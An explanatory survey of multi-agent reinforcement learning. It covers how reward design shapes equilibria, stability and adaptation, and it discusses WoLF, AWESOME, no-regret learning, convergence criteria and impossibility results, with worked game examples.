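# Designing rewards for multi-agent reinforcement learning so that policies settle and still adapt

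## Games, rewards and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as programs or robots, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes the situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that have brought higher rewards. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Buşoniu, Babuška and De Schutter, 2010) lists robotics, distributed control, telecommunications and economics among the applications. In these fields, a programmer can rarely work out good behaviour for every agent in advance.

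A single agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. When there are several agents, each one's reward depends on what the others do, so they cannot all maximise their rewards independently. Researchers therefore have to specify what counts as success, and Buşoniu and colleagues group the proposed goals into stability and adaptation. Stability means that the agents' policies, their rules for choosing actions, converge to fixed policies. Adaptation means that an agent maintains or improves its performance as the other agents change their policies. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) adopts both goals and adds that the reward functions determine which dynamics emerge, so the choice of rewards affects both stability and adaptation.

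### Markov games, policies and returns

The standard model of multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of $n$ agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function $R_i(s, a, s')$ for each agent $i$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At each step, all agents observe the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the probabilities of the next state $s'$, and each agent $i$ receives the reward $R_i(s, a, s')$. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, the usual model of single-agent reinforcement learning. A Markov game with one state is a repeated matrix game.

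An agent's policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability with which it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The policy is stationary if these probabilities do not change over time. An agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. The superscript $\pi$ stands for the policies of all the agents together, since each agent's return depends on all of them.

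In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through a two-agent case in which the game alternates between two states whatever the agents do, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under one pair of stationary policies, the first agent earns on average −0.3 in state 0 and 1.75 in state 1. Its returns therefore satisfy $V(0) = -0.3 + 0.9\,V(1)$ and $V(1) = 1.75 + 0.9\,V(0)$, which gives 6.71 and 7.79. These returns depend on both agents' policies, and against an opponent that plays as well as possible, the first agent can guarantee itself at most 4.74 from state 0.

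### Best responses and Nash equilibria

Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except agent $i$, and $J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for agent $i$'s expected return from the start of play. A best response is a policy that earns agent $i$ the most, given what the others do:

$$\mathrm{BR}_i(\pi_{-i}) = \arg\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. In symbols, $J_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$.

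The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known two-by-two example. Each cell lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent receives a reward of 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent receives 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent then receives 1, although each would receive 3 if both cooperated.

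Finite Markov games with discounting always have a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to papers by Fink and by Takahashi in 1964. No agent can gain by switching on its own to another policy, even one that uses the whole history of play. The equilibrium may require agents to randomise, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) points out that it need not be unique. In the battle of the sexes, for example, two agents earn a reward only if they choose the same venue, and each prefers a different one. Garrido-Merchán counts three equilibria in this game. Two give one agent 2 and the other 1. In the third, both agents randomise, often choose different venues, and earn an average of 2/3 each. Reporting only that the agents "converged to a Nash equilibrium"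 therefore leaves unclear which of these rewards they earn.

### What the rewards decide

Reward functions fall into three types. Rewards are common when every agent receives the same number, as in a team of robots with one shared score. They are opposed, or zero-sum, when there are two agents and one's gain is the other's loss. All other rewards are mixed, or general-sum, including those in the prisoner's dilemma and in most situations where the agents have different owners. "The best joint policy" has an unambiguous meaning only when rewards are common. In a mixed game, an equilibrium may not maximize the agents' total reward. A designer who asks only for equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma gets a total of 2 when 6 is possible.

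Changing the rewards changes the game and its set of equilibria. Garrido-Merchán demonstrates this by replacing each agent's reward in the prisoner's dilemma with the sum of both agents' rewards. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 6, one-sided defection gives each 5, and mutual defection gives each 2. Cooperation is now the best response to either action, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The actions are the same, but the agents are solving a different problem, and Garrido-Merchán insists that a designer should report this as a change of problem, not as a way to speed up learning on the original one.

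Rewards can also change what agents learn without changing the intended equilibria. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both choose action A, 1 if both choose action B, and nothing if they differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria. An agent that expects its partner to choose A with probability $q$ should choose A when $3q > 1 - q$, or $q > 1/4$. If matching on A earned only 1, the same two equilibria would exist, but the threshold would be 1/2. With the higher reward, agents can end up at A even if each initially expects the other to be more likely to choose B. In Garrido-Merchán's simulation, agents that initially gave A a probability of 0.49 and always best-responded to their partner's past behaviour chose A from the first step onward.

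### Gradient learning and the moving target

Many modern methods learn by policy gradient. The agent describes its policy by adjustable parameters $\theta_i$, estimates how its return would change if it altered each parameter slightly, and takes a small step in the direction of improvement:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. When the parameters are simply the action probabilities in each state, the agent also has to adjust the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. The update then favours actions that earn more on average against the others' current policies, with more weight on states that come up often.

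Those "current policies" are the source of the main difficulty. Suppose for a moment that every agent except $i$ keeps its policy fixed. From agent $i$'s side the others are then just one more source of chance, and averaging over their choices gives the transition function that agent $i$ effectively faces:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big) \, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

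*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of this formula for agents that choose from their own observations. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) averages the reward in the same way, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process for agent $i$ alone. A solution to that process is a best response to the other agents.

The construction fails once the other agents learn too. Suppose two robots must both push a heavy door to open it. If the second robot pushes one time in five, a push by the first opens the door with probability 0.2. Once the second has learned to push nine times in ten, the same push succeeds with probability 0.9, although the door has not changed. Lin and colleagues note more generally that an agent's expected return can change between updates even if its own policy does not. Convergence proofs for single-agent methods no longer apply because they assume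 constant transition probabilities and rewards. Stored experience also goes out of date because it records how the other agents used to behave.

Buşoniu and colleagues call learning alongside other learning agents a moving-target learning problem, and Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. If agent A always plays Rock, agent B's best response is Paper. Once B has learned this, A does better with Scissors, and then B's best response is Rock. The payoffs stay constant throughout. The only case in which neither agent can gain by switching is when both play each action with probability 1/3. A change in the environment itself, such as new dynamics or a new reward structure, is a separate problem, and *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a multi-agent system can face both.

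The word "stationary" needs some care here, because the literature applies it to three things:

- A stationary policy is a rule for choosing actions that stays the same over time.
- A stationary environment is one in which the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each next state and reward.
- A stationary point of learning is a set of policies at which the learning rule makes no further change.

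An agent that always plays Rock has a stationary policy, and it gives its opponent a stationary environment. But if the opponent always plays Paper, the two policies are not at a stationary point for two gradient learners, because the Rock player could still improve by playing Scissors more often.

For gradient learning, a stationary point is a joint policy $\theta^*$ at which no agent can raise its return, to first order, by a small permitted change in its own parameters:

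$$(\theta_i' - \theta_i^*)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} J_i(\theta^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every permitted } \theta_i'.$$

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the points where gradient learning can stop are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided that states and actions are finite, the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, and every state has some chance of occurring under every policy. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the equivalence to a wider class of games, in which an agent's objective need not be a sum of rewards. Neither result implies that gradient learning reaches an equilibrium, and it can fail to converge even in games with a single state.

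### Regret and average play

One can also judge a learner without mentioning equilibrium, by asking how much more it would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In a repeated matrix game with payoffs $u_i$, agent $i$'s regret after $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{a_i'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \right].$$

The comparison holds the other agents' past actions fixed, even though those agents might have reacted to a different choice. A no-regret learner's average regret, $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$, goes to zero or below as $T$ grows, however the others behave.

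Follow-the-regularized-leader is a large family of such learners. The "leader" is the strategy that would have earned the most so far. Jumping straight to it each round makes an agent erratic and easy to exploit, so the rule subtracts a penalty $\mathcal{R}$, the regulariser, which keeps the choice from becoming too extreme:

$$x^{t+1} = \arg\max_{x} \Big\{ \Big\langle x, \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} u^{\tau} \Big\rangle - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathcal{R}(x) \Big\}.$$

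Here $x$ is a list of action probabilities and $u^{\tau}$ lists what each action would have earned in round $\tau$. With negative entropy as the penalty, the rule becomes multiplicative weights. The agent then plays each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta \times \text{total payoff so far}}$. If one of two actions has a total payoff of 10 and the other 0, then at $\eta = 0.1$ the agent plays the better one about 73% of the time. With a well-chosen step size, regret grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret shrinks as $T$ grows.

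*(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that follow the regularized leader can stall at a strategy far from the best one available, because it depends on the whole history of payoffs. A learner whose strategy has stopped changing may therefore not have found a best response.

What no-regret learners do reach, on average, is a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions that no agent gains by abandoning for a fixed action before the draw:

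$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and action } a_i'.$$

Under the empirical distribution of joint actions over $T$ rounds, the most any agent could gain by such a switch is the largest regret among the agents divided by $T$. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) gives this bound as a background result.

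The condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium is weak. For example, two rock-paper-scissors agents might always play the same action as each other, with Rock, Paper and Scissors equally frequent. Both earn 0, and an agent that switched to any fixed action would still earn 0 on average, so Garrido-Merchán can call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. But an agent that knew it was about to play Rock would know that its opponent was too, and could win by playing Paper. In a Nash equilibrium, an agent can't gain by switching after learning its own action.

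The result also does not cover the policies that the agents are using at any given moment. Garrido-Merchán ran multiplicative weights against itself on rock-paper-scissors with $\eta = 0.1$, starting one agent at probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the other at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Over 2,000 steps, the two policies moved away from the equilibrium. Their combined Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a standard measure of the gap between probability distributions, rose from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first agent's probability of playing Rock fell from 0.40 to 0.138. The time average of their play still converges to the equilibrium.

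## Stating what must settle and what must adapt

In the rock-paper-scissors run described above, average play approached the equilibrium while the agents' policies moved away from it. Those agents count as stable if the designer required only average play to converge, but not if the policies themselves had to converge. To make the requirement checkable, the designer has to specify which quantity must settle, which learners it must settle against, and how much reward the agents may lose when something changes.

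Buşoniu and colleagues argue that designers should require both stability and adaptation. A stable agent is easier to analyse, so a designer can give performance guarantees for it, and the other agents have to adjust only to slower changes in its behaviour. Adaptation is necessary because the other agents' behaviour is generally unpredictable. But an agent never settles if it reacts to every change in its partner's play, and it cannot react at all once it stops learning. Buşoniu and colleagues therefore hold that no algorithm can achieve perfect stability and perfect adaptation together, and that an algorithm should guarantee bounds on both. They also want bounds on performance during learning, since most guarantees concern only the long run.

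Researchers have defined the two goals precisely in several ways, which Buşoniu and colleagues collected in a table first published in 2008. The right-hand column here explains each pair.

| Stability | Adaptation | What the pair requires |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Rationality | The policy settles, and it settles on a best response if the others become stationary |
| Convergence | No-regret | The policy settles, and the agent earns at least as much as any fixed strategy would have |
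| None | Targeted optimality, compatibility, safety | Average reward reaches a stated level against each class of opponent |
| Opponent-independent | Opponent-aware | The agent reaches its part of an equilibrium whatever the others do, or it models them and responds |
| Equilibrium learning | Best-response learning | The agent learns an equilibrium policy, or the best reply to the others' actual policies |
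| Prediction | Rationality, in the sense of maximising expected return given one's models of the others | The agent models the others accurately and makes the best use of those models |

Most of these conditions concern games with a single state. Some extend to Markov games when applied separately in each state, with expected returns in place of immediate rewards. Buşoniu and colleagues warn that it is unclear how convergence in each state relates to performance in the whole game.

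### Rationality and convergence

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed the first pair in the table in 2001. Their two properties are:

- **Rationality.** If the other agents' policies converge to stationary policies, the learner's policy converges to a stationary policy that is a best response to them.
- **Convergence.** The learner's policy converges to a stationary policy.

The second property, convergence, has to be restricted because no learner can be sure of converging against every possible opponent without giving up rationality, as Powers and Shoham point out in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. Bowling and Veloso therefore require convergence only in self-play, where every agent uses the same learning algorithm. In mixed-play, agents use different algorithms. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe mixed-play as less common in research than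 self-play and as having a worse moving-target problem.

Together, the two properties lead to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every agent is rational and every agent's policy converges, so that $\pi_i^t \to \pi_i^*$ for each $i$. The policies of the agents other than $i$ then converge to the stationary policies $\pi_{-i}^*$, so by rationality agent $i$'s policy converges to a best response to $\pi_{-i}^*$. A sequence has only one limit, so that best response must be $\pi_i^*$. The same argument applies to every agent, so the limit policies form a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not show which equilibrium the agents reach.

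Several well-known algorithms are rational or convergent, but not both. In independent Q-learning, each agent keeps a running estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each of its own actions in each state, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, notes that Q-learning computes a best response against stationary opponents, so it is rational. It does not converge in general, because an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on a mixture such as 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. Joint-action learners estimate a value for every combination of actions and count how often the others have chosen each action. They are also rational, and they fail to converge in games that require such a mixture for the same reason.

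Minimax-Q, an algorithm for two agents with opposed rewards, has the reverse problem. In each state the agent chooses the mixture of actions with the best worst-case value. In self-play this leads to equilibrium, but the agent keeps the same cautious policy against an opponent it could beat. Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays Rock 80% of the time and the other two actions 10% each. Always playing Paper would earn 0.7 per round on average, but a minimax-Q agent still plays all three actions equally and earns 0.

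### Learning faster when losing

Bowling and Veloso's own algorithm uses a higher learning rate when the agent is doing badly and a lower one when it is doing well, since the other agents will probably soon change their behaviour in response. Bowling (2003), in *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations*, calls this principle WoLF, for "Win or Learn Fast".

WoLF policy hill-climbing applies this principle to a Q-learner that shifts its policy in small steps. The agent has two step sizes, $\delta_w$ for winning and a larger $\delta_l$ for losing, and repeats the following:

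1. In state $s$, it draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, with some exploration.
2. After receiving reward $r$ and reaching state $s'$, it updates its estimate with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

3. It updates $\bar\pi(\cdot \mid s)$, the average of all the policies it has used in that state.
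4. It compares $\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)$, the estimated value of its current policy, with the same sum for $\bar\pi$. If the current policy is worth more, the agent is winning and uses $\delta_w$. Otherwise it uses $\delta_l$.
5. It raises the probability of the action with the highest estimate by that step size and lowers the others equally, keeping all the probabilities between 0 and 1.

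Suppose an agent estimates that heads is worth 0.2 and tails −0.2, and its average policy plays each half the time. Its step size is 0.01 when it is winning and 0.02 when it is losing. If it currently plays heads with probability 0.7, its policy is worth 0.08 and the average policy is worth 0, so it is winning and moves to 0.71. If it plays heads with probability 0.3, it is losing and moves to 0.32.

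Matching pennies shows why the unequal steps help. Two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the agents' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Agent 1 then earns $4xy$ on average and agent 2 earns $-4xy$, so gradient learning in very small steps follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4\eta_1 y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -4\eta_2 x.$$

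If the two rates are equal and constant, $x^2 + y^2$ never changes, and the policies keep circling the equilibrium. Under WoLF, agent 1 learns slowly when $xy$ is positive and fast when it is negative, and agent 2 does the opposite. Solving the equations for each quarter-turn shows that it multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{\delta_w/\delta_l}$. If the losing rate is twice the winning rate, this factor is about 0.71, and a full circuit reduces the distance to a quarter of its original value. For example, if agent 1 starts at 0.5 and agent 2 at 0.9, agent 2 is at 0.6 after one circuit.

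Bowling and Veloso used that ratio of 2 when they ran the practical algorithm against itself for a million steps. In matching pennies, ordinary policy hill-climbing with a single step size kept oscillating around the equilibrium, while the oscillations under WoLF shrank. In rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary version circled the equilibrium, while the WoLF version spiralled towards it.

Their proof covers only an idealised version, WoLF-IGA, in repeated games with two agents and two actions each. It also assumes that each agent can observe the probabilities in its opponent's policy and that the learning steps are infinitely small (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006, *AWESOME*). The rock-paper-scissors run has three actions and finite steps, so the proof does not cover its convergence, which was only observed. Bowling's thesis likewise relies on experiments for games with several states.

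### Convergence in any repeated game

Conitzer and Sandholm removed all four restrictions. Their algorithm, AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium"), works for any finite number of agents and actions. It converges to a Nash equilibrium in self-play and to a best response against opponents that eventually become stationary. Each agent needs to see only the others' actions.

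Each agent computes an equilibrium in advance and begins by playing its part. It divides play into blocks of rounds, and after each block it compares every agent's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities. If a frequency is too far off, the agent drops the assumption that everyone is playing the equilibrium. It then picks an action at random and keeps to it unless another would have done significantly better against the others' recent play. It also compares each block with the one before. A large difference suggests that someone is still changing policy, so the agent discards what it has learned and returns to the equilibrium.

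If the blocks had constant length, this procedure would never settle, because an unusual run of random actions would eventually trigger another restart. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore lengthen the blocks and tighten the thresholds over time, at rates that leave a positive probability, after any restart, that no other follows. From this they prove convergence with probability 1 in both cases, although the agents may end at a different equilibrium from the one they computed.

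In one experiment, the opponent played Rock with probability 0.4 and Paper with probability 0.6. AWESOME started with the equilibrium strategy and then switched to the best response. Fictitious play, in which an agent best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, switched to it sooner. In self-play on Shapley's game, a three-action game in which fictitious play cycles without converging, AWESOME stayed at the equilibrium throughout. This is evidence that AWESOME avoids leaving an equilibrium by mistake, but not that it can find one, because it had computed the equilibrium beforehand.

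The guarantee still requires that the game have one state, that the agents know its rewards and can compute an equilibrium, and that all copies compute the same one. A designer who wrote the rewards for a small repeated task may be able to meet these conditions, but they are much harder to meet in a task with many states and unknown dynamics.

### Requirements on reward

Rationality and convergence restrict how agents play, but Powers and Shoham object that a designer usually cares about what the agents earn. They find the demand for a stationary policy especially hard to justify. In the game of Chicken, an agent that dares while the other yields earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both yield they earn 2 each, and if both dare they earn nothing. Two agents that take turns daring average 2.5 each, while two that independently use the same stationary policy can average at most about 2.08. Rationality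 and convergence also hold only in the limit, so they allow any amount of loss in a finite period.

The no-regret condition does concern reward, but it does not account for how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's previous move. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 per round. Defecting against the same moves would have earned 5, so the agent's regret grows by 2 per round. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, but has no regret. As Powers and Shoham observe, the no-regret condition therefore rules out always cooperating, even though it is more profitable here.

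An algorithm can have no regret and also converge, under restrictive conditions. Banerjee and Peng, in *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, recall that their earlier algorithm, ReDVaLeR, guaranteed a best response to stationary opponents together with either bounded regret or convergence to equilibrium in self-play. It had to distinguish self-play from other changing opponents, and all agents had to know their parts of the same equilibrium. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, report that a later algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, has no regret and also converges to equilibrium in self-play between two agents with two actions each.

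Powers and Shoham's alternative sets a minimum average reward for each kind of opponent. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, there must be a number of rounds $T_0$ after which the agent meets all three of these conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$:

- **Targeted optimality.** Against any opponent in a class chosen by the designer, average reward is at least $V_{\mathrm{BR}} - \varepsilon$, where $V_{\mathrm{BR}}$ is the value of a best response to that opponent.
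- **Compatibility.** In self-play, average reward is at least $V_{\mathrm{self}} - \varepsilon$. To find $V_{\mathrm{self}}$, discard every Nash equilibrium that another one improves on for some agent without making any agent worse off. $V_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the least the agent earns in those that remain.
- **Safety.** Against any opponent, average reward is at least $V_{\mathrm{sec}} - \varepsilon$, where the security value is what the agent can guarantee itself:

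$$V_{\mathrm{sec}} = \max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \mathbb{E}[u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)].$$

In the battle of the sexes, each agent gets an average reward of 2/3 in the randomised equilibrium, and both agents get more in either of the other two equilibria. Compatibility therefore rules out the randomised equilibrium and requires an average reward of about 1, the smaller reward in the other two. A requirement to converge to any Nash equilibrium would allow the randomised one.

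The definition also requires that the waiting time $T_0$ grow at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, the number of outcomes and the range $b$ of the payoffs. Powers and Shoham give an algorithm that meets all three conditions in two-agent repeated games when the target class is stationary opponents. Its $T_0$ is proportional to $(b/\varepsilon)^3/\delta$, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the waiting time by eight. They tested it in a tournament over a large collection of games, with 200,000 rounds per match. In the last 20,000 rounds, it earned more than every rival algorithm against each opponent except itself, and in self-play it came a close second.

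An algorithm can meet these conditions without settling on a stationary policy. A designer who needs predictable behaviour, for instance because people work alongside the robots, has to make settling a separate requirement.

### The dispute over equilibrium as a goal

Shoham and colleagues widened this criticism in a position paper that drew a series of replies in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2007. They asked why researchers should worry if learning fails to reach an equilibrium of the game played in each round. One of their examples is this game, with the row agent's reward listed first.

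| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for the row agent whatever the column agent does, and the column agent's best response to Down is Left. The equilibrium therefore gives the row agent 2 and the column agent 1. But if the row agent keeps playing Up, a column agent that learns will move to Right, and they will get 3 and 2. The row agent does better by teaching the column agent than by best-responding to it. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching can't be separated when several agents adapt. They add that no agent can consider every possible strategy in complex repeated games, which makes equilibrium less useful for predicting how agents will play and for advising them how to play.

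They also separate five aims that researchers often mix together: computing equilibria, describing how people and animals learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another, controlling a team, and earning a high reward among independent agents. They see little role for equilibrium in team control, because the agents are not free to depart from their assigned algorithm.

Stone's reply goes further, with the example of simulated robot soccer, in which each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and makes decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. One could model this as a game, but Stone saw little hope of identifying any equilibrium with the methods of the time and argued that such problems call for other approaches. He also noted that teaching works only if the other agents learn. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and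 Levine (2007) answer that only some of the five aims matter for economics. Economists have a reason to study equilibrium because they want to know when actual play will resemble one.

Conitzer and Sandholm had already defended single-round equilibrium as a minimum requirement. Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can also be an equilibrium, but only if the agents give future rounds enough weight. If agents repeat a game only as training, there may be no meaningful way to weigh future rounds. They also defended the requirement to best-respond to stationary opponents, even though an opponent that never improves may seem unrealistic. Such an opponent could be a hand-written program, a broken agent that cannot change its behaviour, or an agent that accepts a modest reward.

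Independent learners each follow their own reward, so if their behaviour is not an equilibrium, at least one of them can gain by changing what it does. Behaviour must therefore be an equilibrium to last, but the reward designer must still check that it is good. However, Bowling's thesis shows that when agents have limitations, such as physical constraints or a simplified view of the task, an equilibrium within those limits may not exist.

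### What it means to converge

A requirement that "learning converges" can refer to any of four things.

**Average play** settles when the frequencies of joint actions over the whole run approach a limit or a set of equilibria. No-regret learners usually converge only in this sense. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that an agent's average play can match a randomised equilibrium even if the agent never randomises. The designer could stop the learning and install the average policy, but the agents would then no longer adapt.

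**Last-iterate convergence** means that the policies in use converge, so that $\pi^t \to \pi^*$. A designer who wants predictable behaviour from agents that are still learning needs this, and both WoLF-IGA and AWESOME guarantee it under their assumptions.

**Nearby starts only.** For some distance $r$, $\pi^t \to \pi^*$ whenever $\|\pi^0 - \pi^*\| < r$. In the earlier game, where matching on A gives a reward of 3 and matching on B gives 1, agents end at B only if they initially expect A with probability below 1/4. A designer who relies on this guarantee has to control where learning starts or show that the agents will get within $r$ of $\pi^*$ on their own.

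**Convergence to a set** means that the distance from $\pi^t$ to a set of acceptable policies goes to zero, but the policy may still change within the set. If two routes take a robot equally long, every mixture of them is a best response, and the robot may keep changing its mixture without losing any reward. This is harmless if only the reward matters, but it is a failure if other robots need to predict the route.

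### A specification for two robots

Buşoniu and colleagues give an example in which two robots travelling in formation must pass an obstacle. Each can go left, straight or right. Treat their values as the shared reward for one pass:

| | Robot 2 left | Robot 2 straight | Robot 2 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 left** | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 straight** | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| **Robot 1 right** | −10 | −5 | 10 |

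Going left together and going right together are equally good. Requiring only that the robots converge to a Nash equilibrium is too weak, because the game has a third equilibrium in which robot 1 goes left two-thirds of the time, robot 2 goes left one-third of the time, and the average reward is only 3.3. The designer should therefore name the two acceptable outcomes. A full specification might read as follows, with illustrative numbers.

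| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| What converges? | The policies in use, to both robots going left or both going right |
| How closely? | Each robot takes its part of that outcome with probability at least 0.98 |
| How soon and how reliably? | Within 20,000 passes, in at least 95% of training runs |
| Against which learners? | A copy of the same algorithm, from any starting policies |
| What if the partner's policy is fixed? | Average reward comes within 0.5 of a best response |
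| What if the partner behaves in any other way? | Long-run average reward is at least −5.5 |
| How much loss is allowed after a fixed partner switches to another fixed policy? | At most 1,000 in total over the next 200 passes, compared with a best response |
| How much loss is allowed after the environment changes? | At most 4,000 in total before both robots settle on the best remaining outcome |

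The figure of 0.98 leaves each robot 2% of its passes for exploration, which it needs to notice a change. If both robots use the full 2%, their average reward is still at least 9.3. The figure of −5.5 comes from the security value. Robot 1 can guarantee −5 by going left, and robot 2 can by going right. Neither can guarantee more, because its partner might always go straight. Against such a partner, left and right both earn −5, so the specification requires a level of reward and lets the policy move between the two actions.

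The loss limits determine how quickly a robot must react. Suppose both robots go left and robot 2 switches to the right. Robot 1 loses 10 per pass until it follows, so it uses up its allowance of 1,000 in 100 passes. If both were going right and robot 2 switches to the left, they collide and robot 1 loses 20 per pass, so it has only 50 passes to follow. For a neural network controller, these reaction times are targets to test in experiments, because reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, where the agent stores a separate value for each state and action (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

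The last row covers a change that affects both robots. Suppose the left-hand passage closes, so that going left together now earns −10. If robot 2 moves to the right first, robot 1 gains by following, and they return to a reward of 10. If robot 1 reacts first, its best response is to go straight, which earns −5. Neither robot can then improve on −5 by changing only its own action, so this is a Nash equilibrium and the pair may stay there. A test that checked only for stable policies would pass it, but at a loss of 15 per pass, the total loss exceeds the limit of 4,000 after 267 passes.

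## What can be guaranteed, and how rational the agents must be

Whether a learning rule can meet a specification like the one for the two robots depends on the game that the rewards create. Researchers have looked since the 1950s for a practical rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point, without finding one. Several theorems explain part of this failure and show which assumptions a designer has to add to get a guarantee.

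### What no learning rule can promise

A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts its policy without using the other agents' payoffs. Gradient learning and independent Q-learning are both uncoupled. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no smooth uncoupled rule that reacts only to the agents' current policies converges to equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. AWESOME avoids this limit because each agent uses everyone's rewards to compute an equilibrium before play begins. A later uncoupled rule by Hart and Mas-Colell avoids it by moving partly at random, and reaches approximate equilibria.

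*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) allows the learning rule to use everyone's payoffs, and requires only that it change the joint policy continuously, without randomness or memory of earlier play. In some games, every such rule still has starting policies from which the agents cycle, settle on something other than an equilibrium, or leave an equilibrium.

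The example from Milionis and colleagues is a variant of rock-paper-scissors with two agents and three actions each. The joint policies form a solid four-dimensional shape without holes, and the equilibria form a closed loop of six line segments inside it. If every starting policy flowed smoothly into the loop, the motion would shrink the solid shape onto the loop without tearing it, which is topologically impossible. They extend the result to approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small tolerance by deviating. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their method works for tolerances up to about 0.09. It covers a set of games with positive measure, so the result does not require exact payoff values.

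### How far the impossibility reaches

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that the theorem about exact equilibria depends on two special features. One is that the example game is degenerate. A two-agent game is degenerate if some policy that mixes $k$ actions has more than $k$ best responses among the other agent's actions. Randomly drawn payoffs almost never produce such ties, but designers who choose round numbers often do. The two-robot game is degenerate because left and right both earn −5 against a partner that always goes straight. However, degeneracy alone does not make a game impossible to learn.

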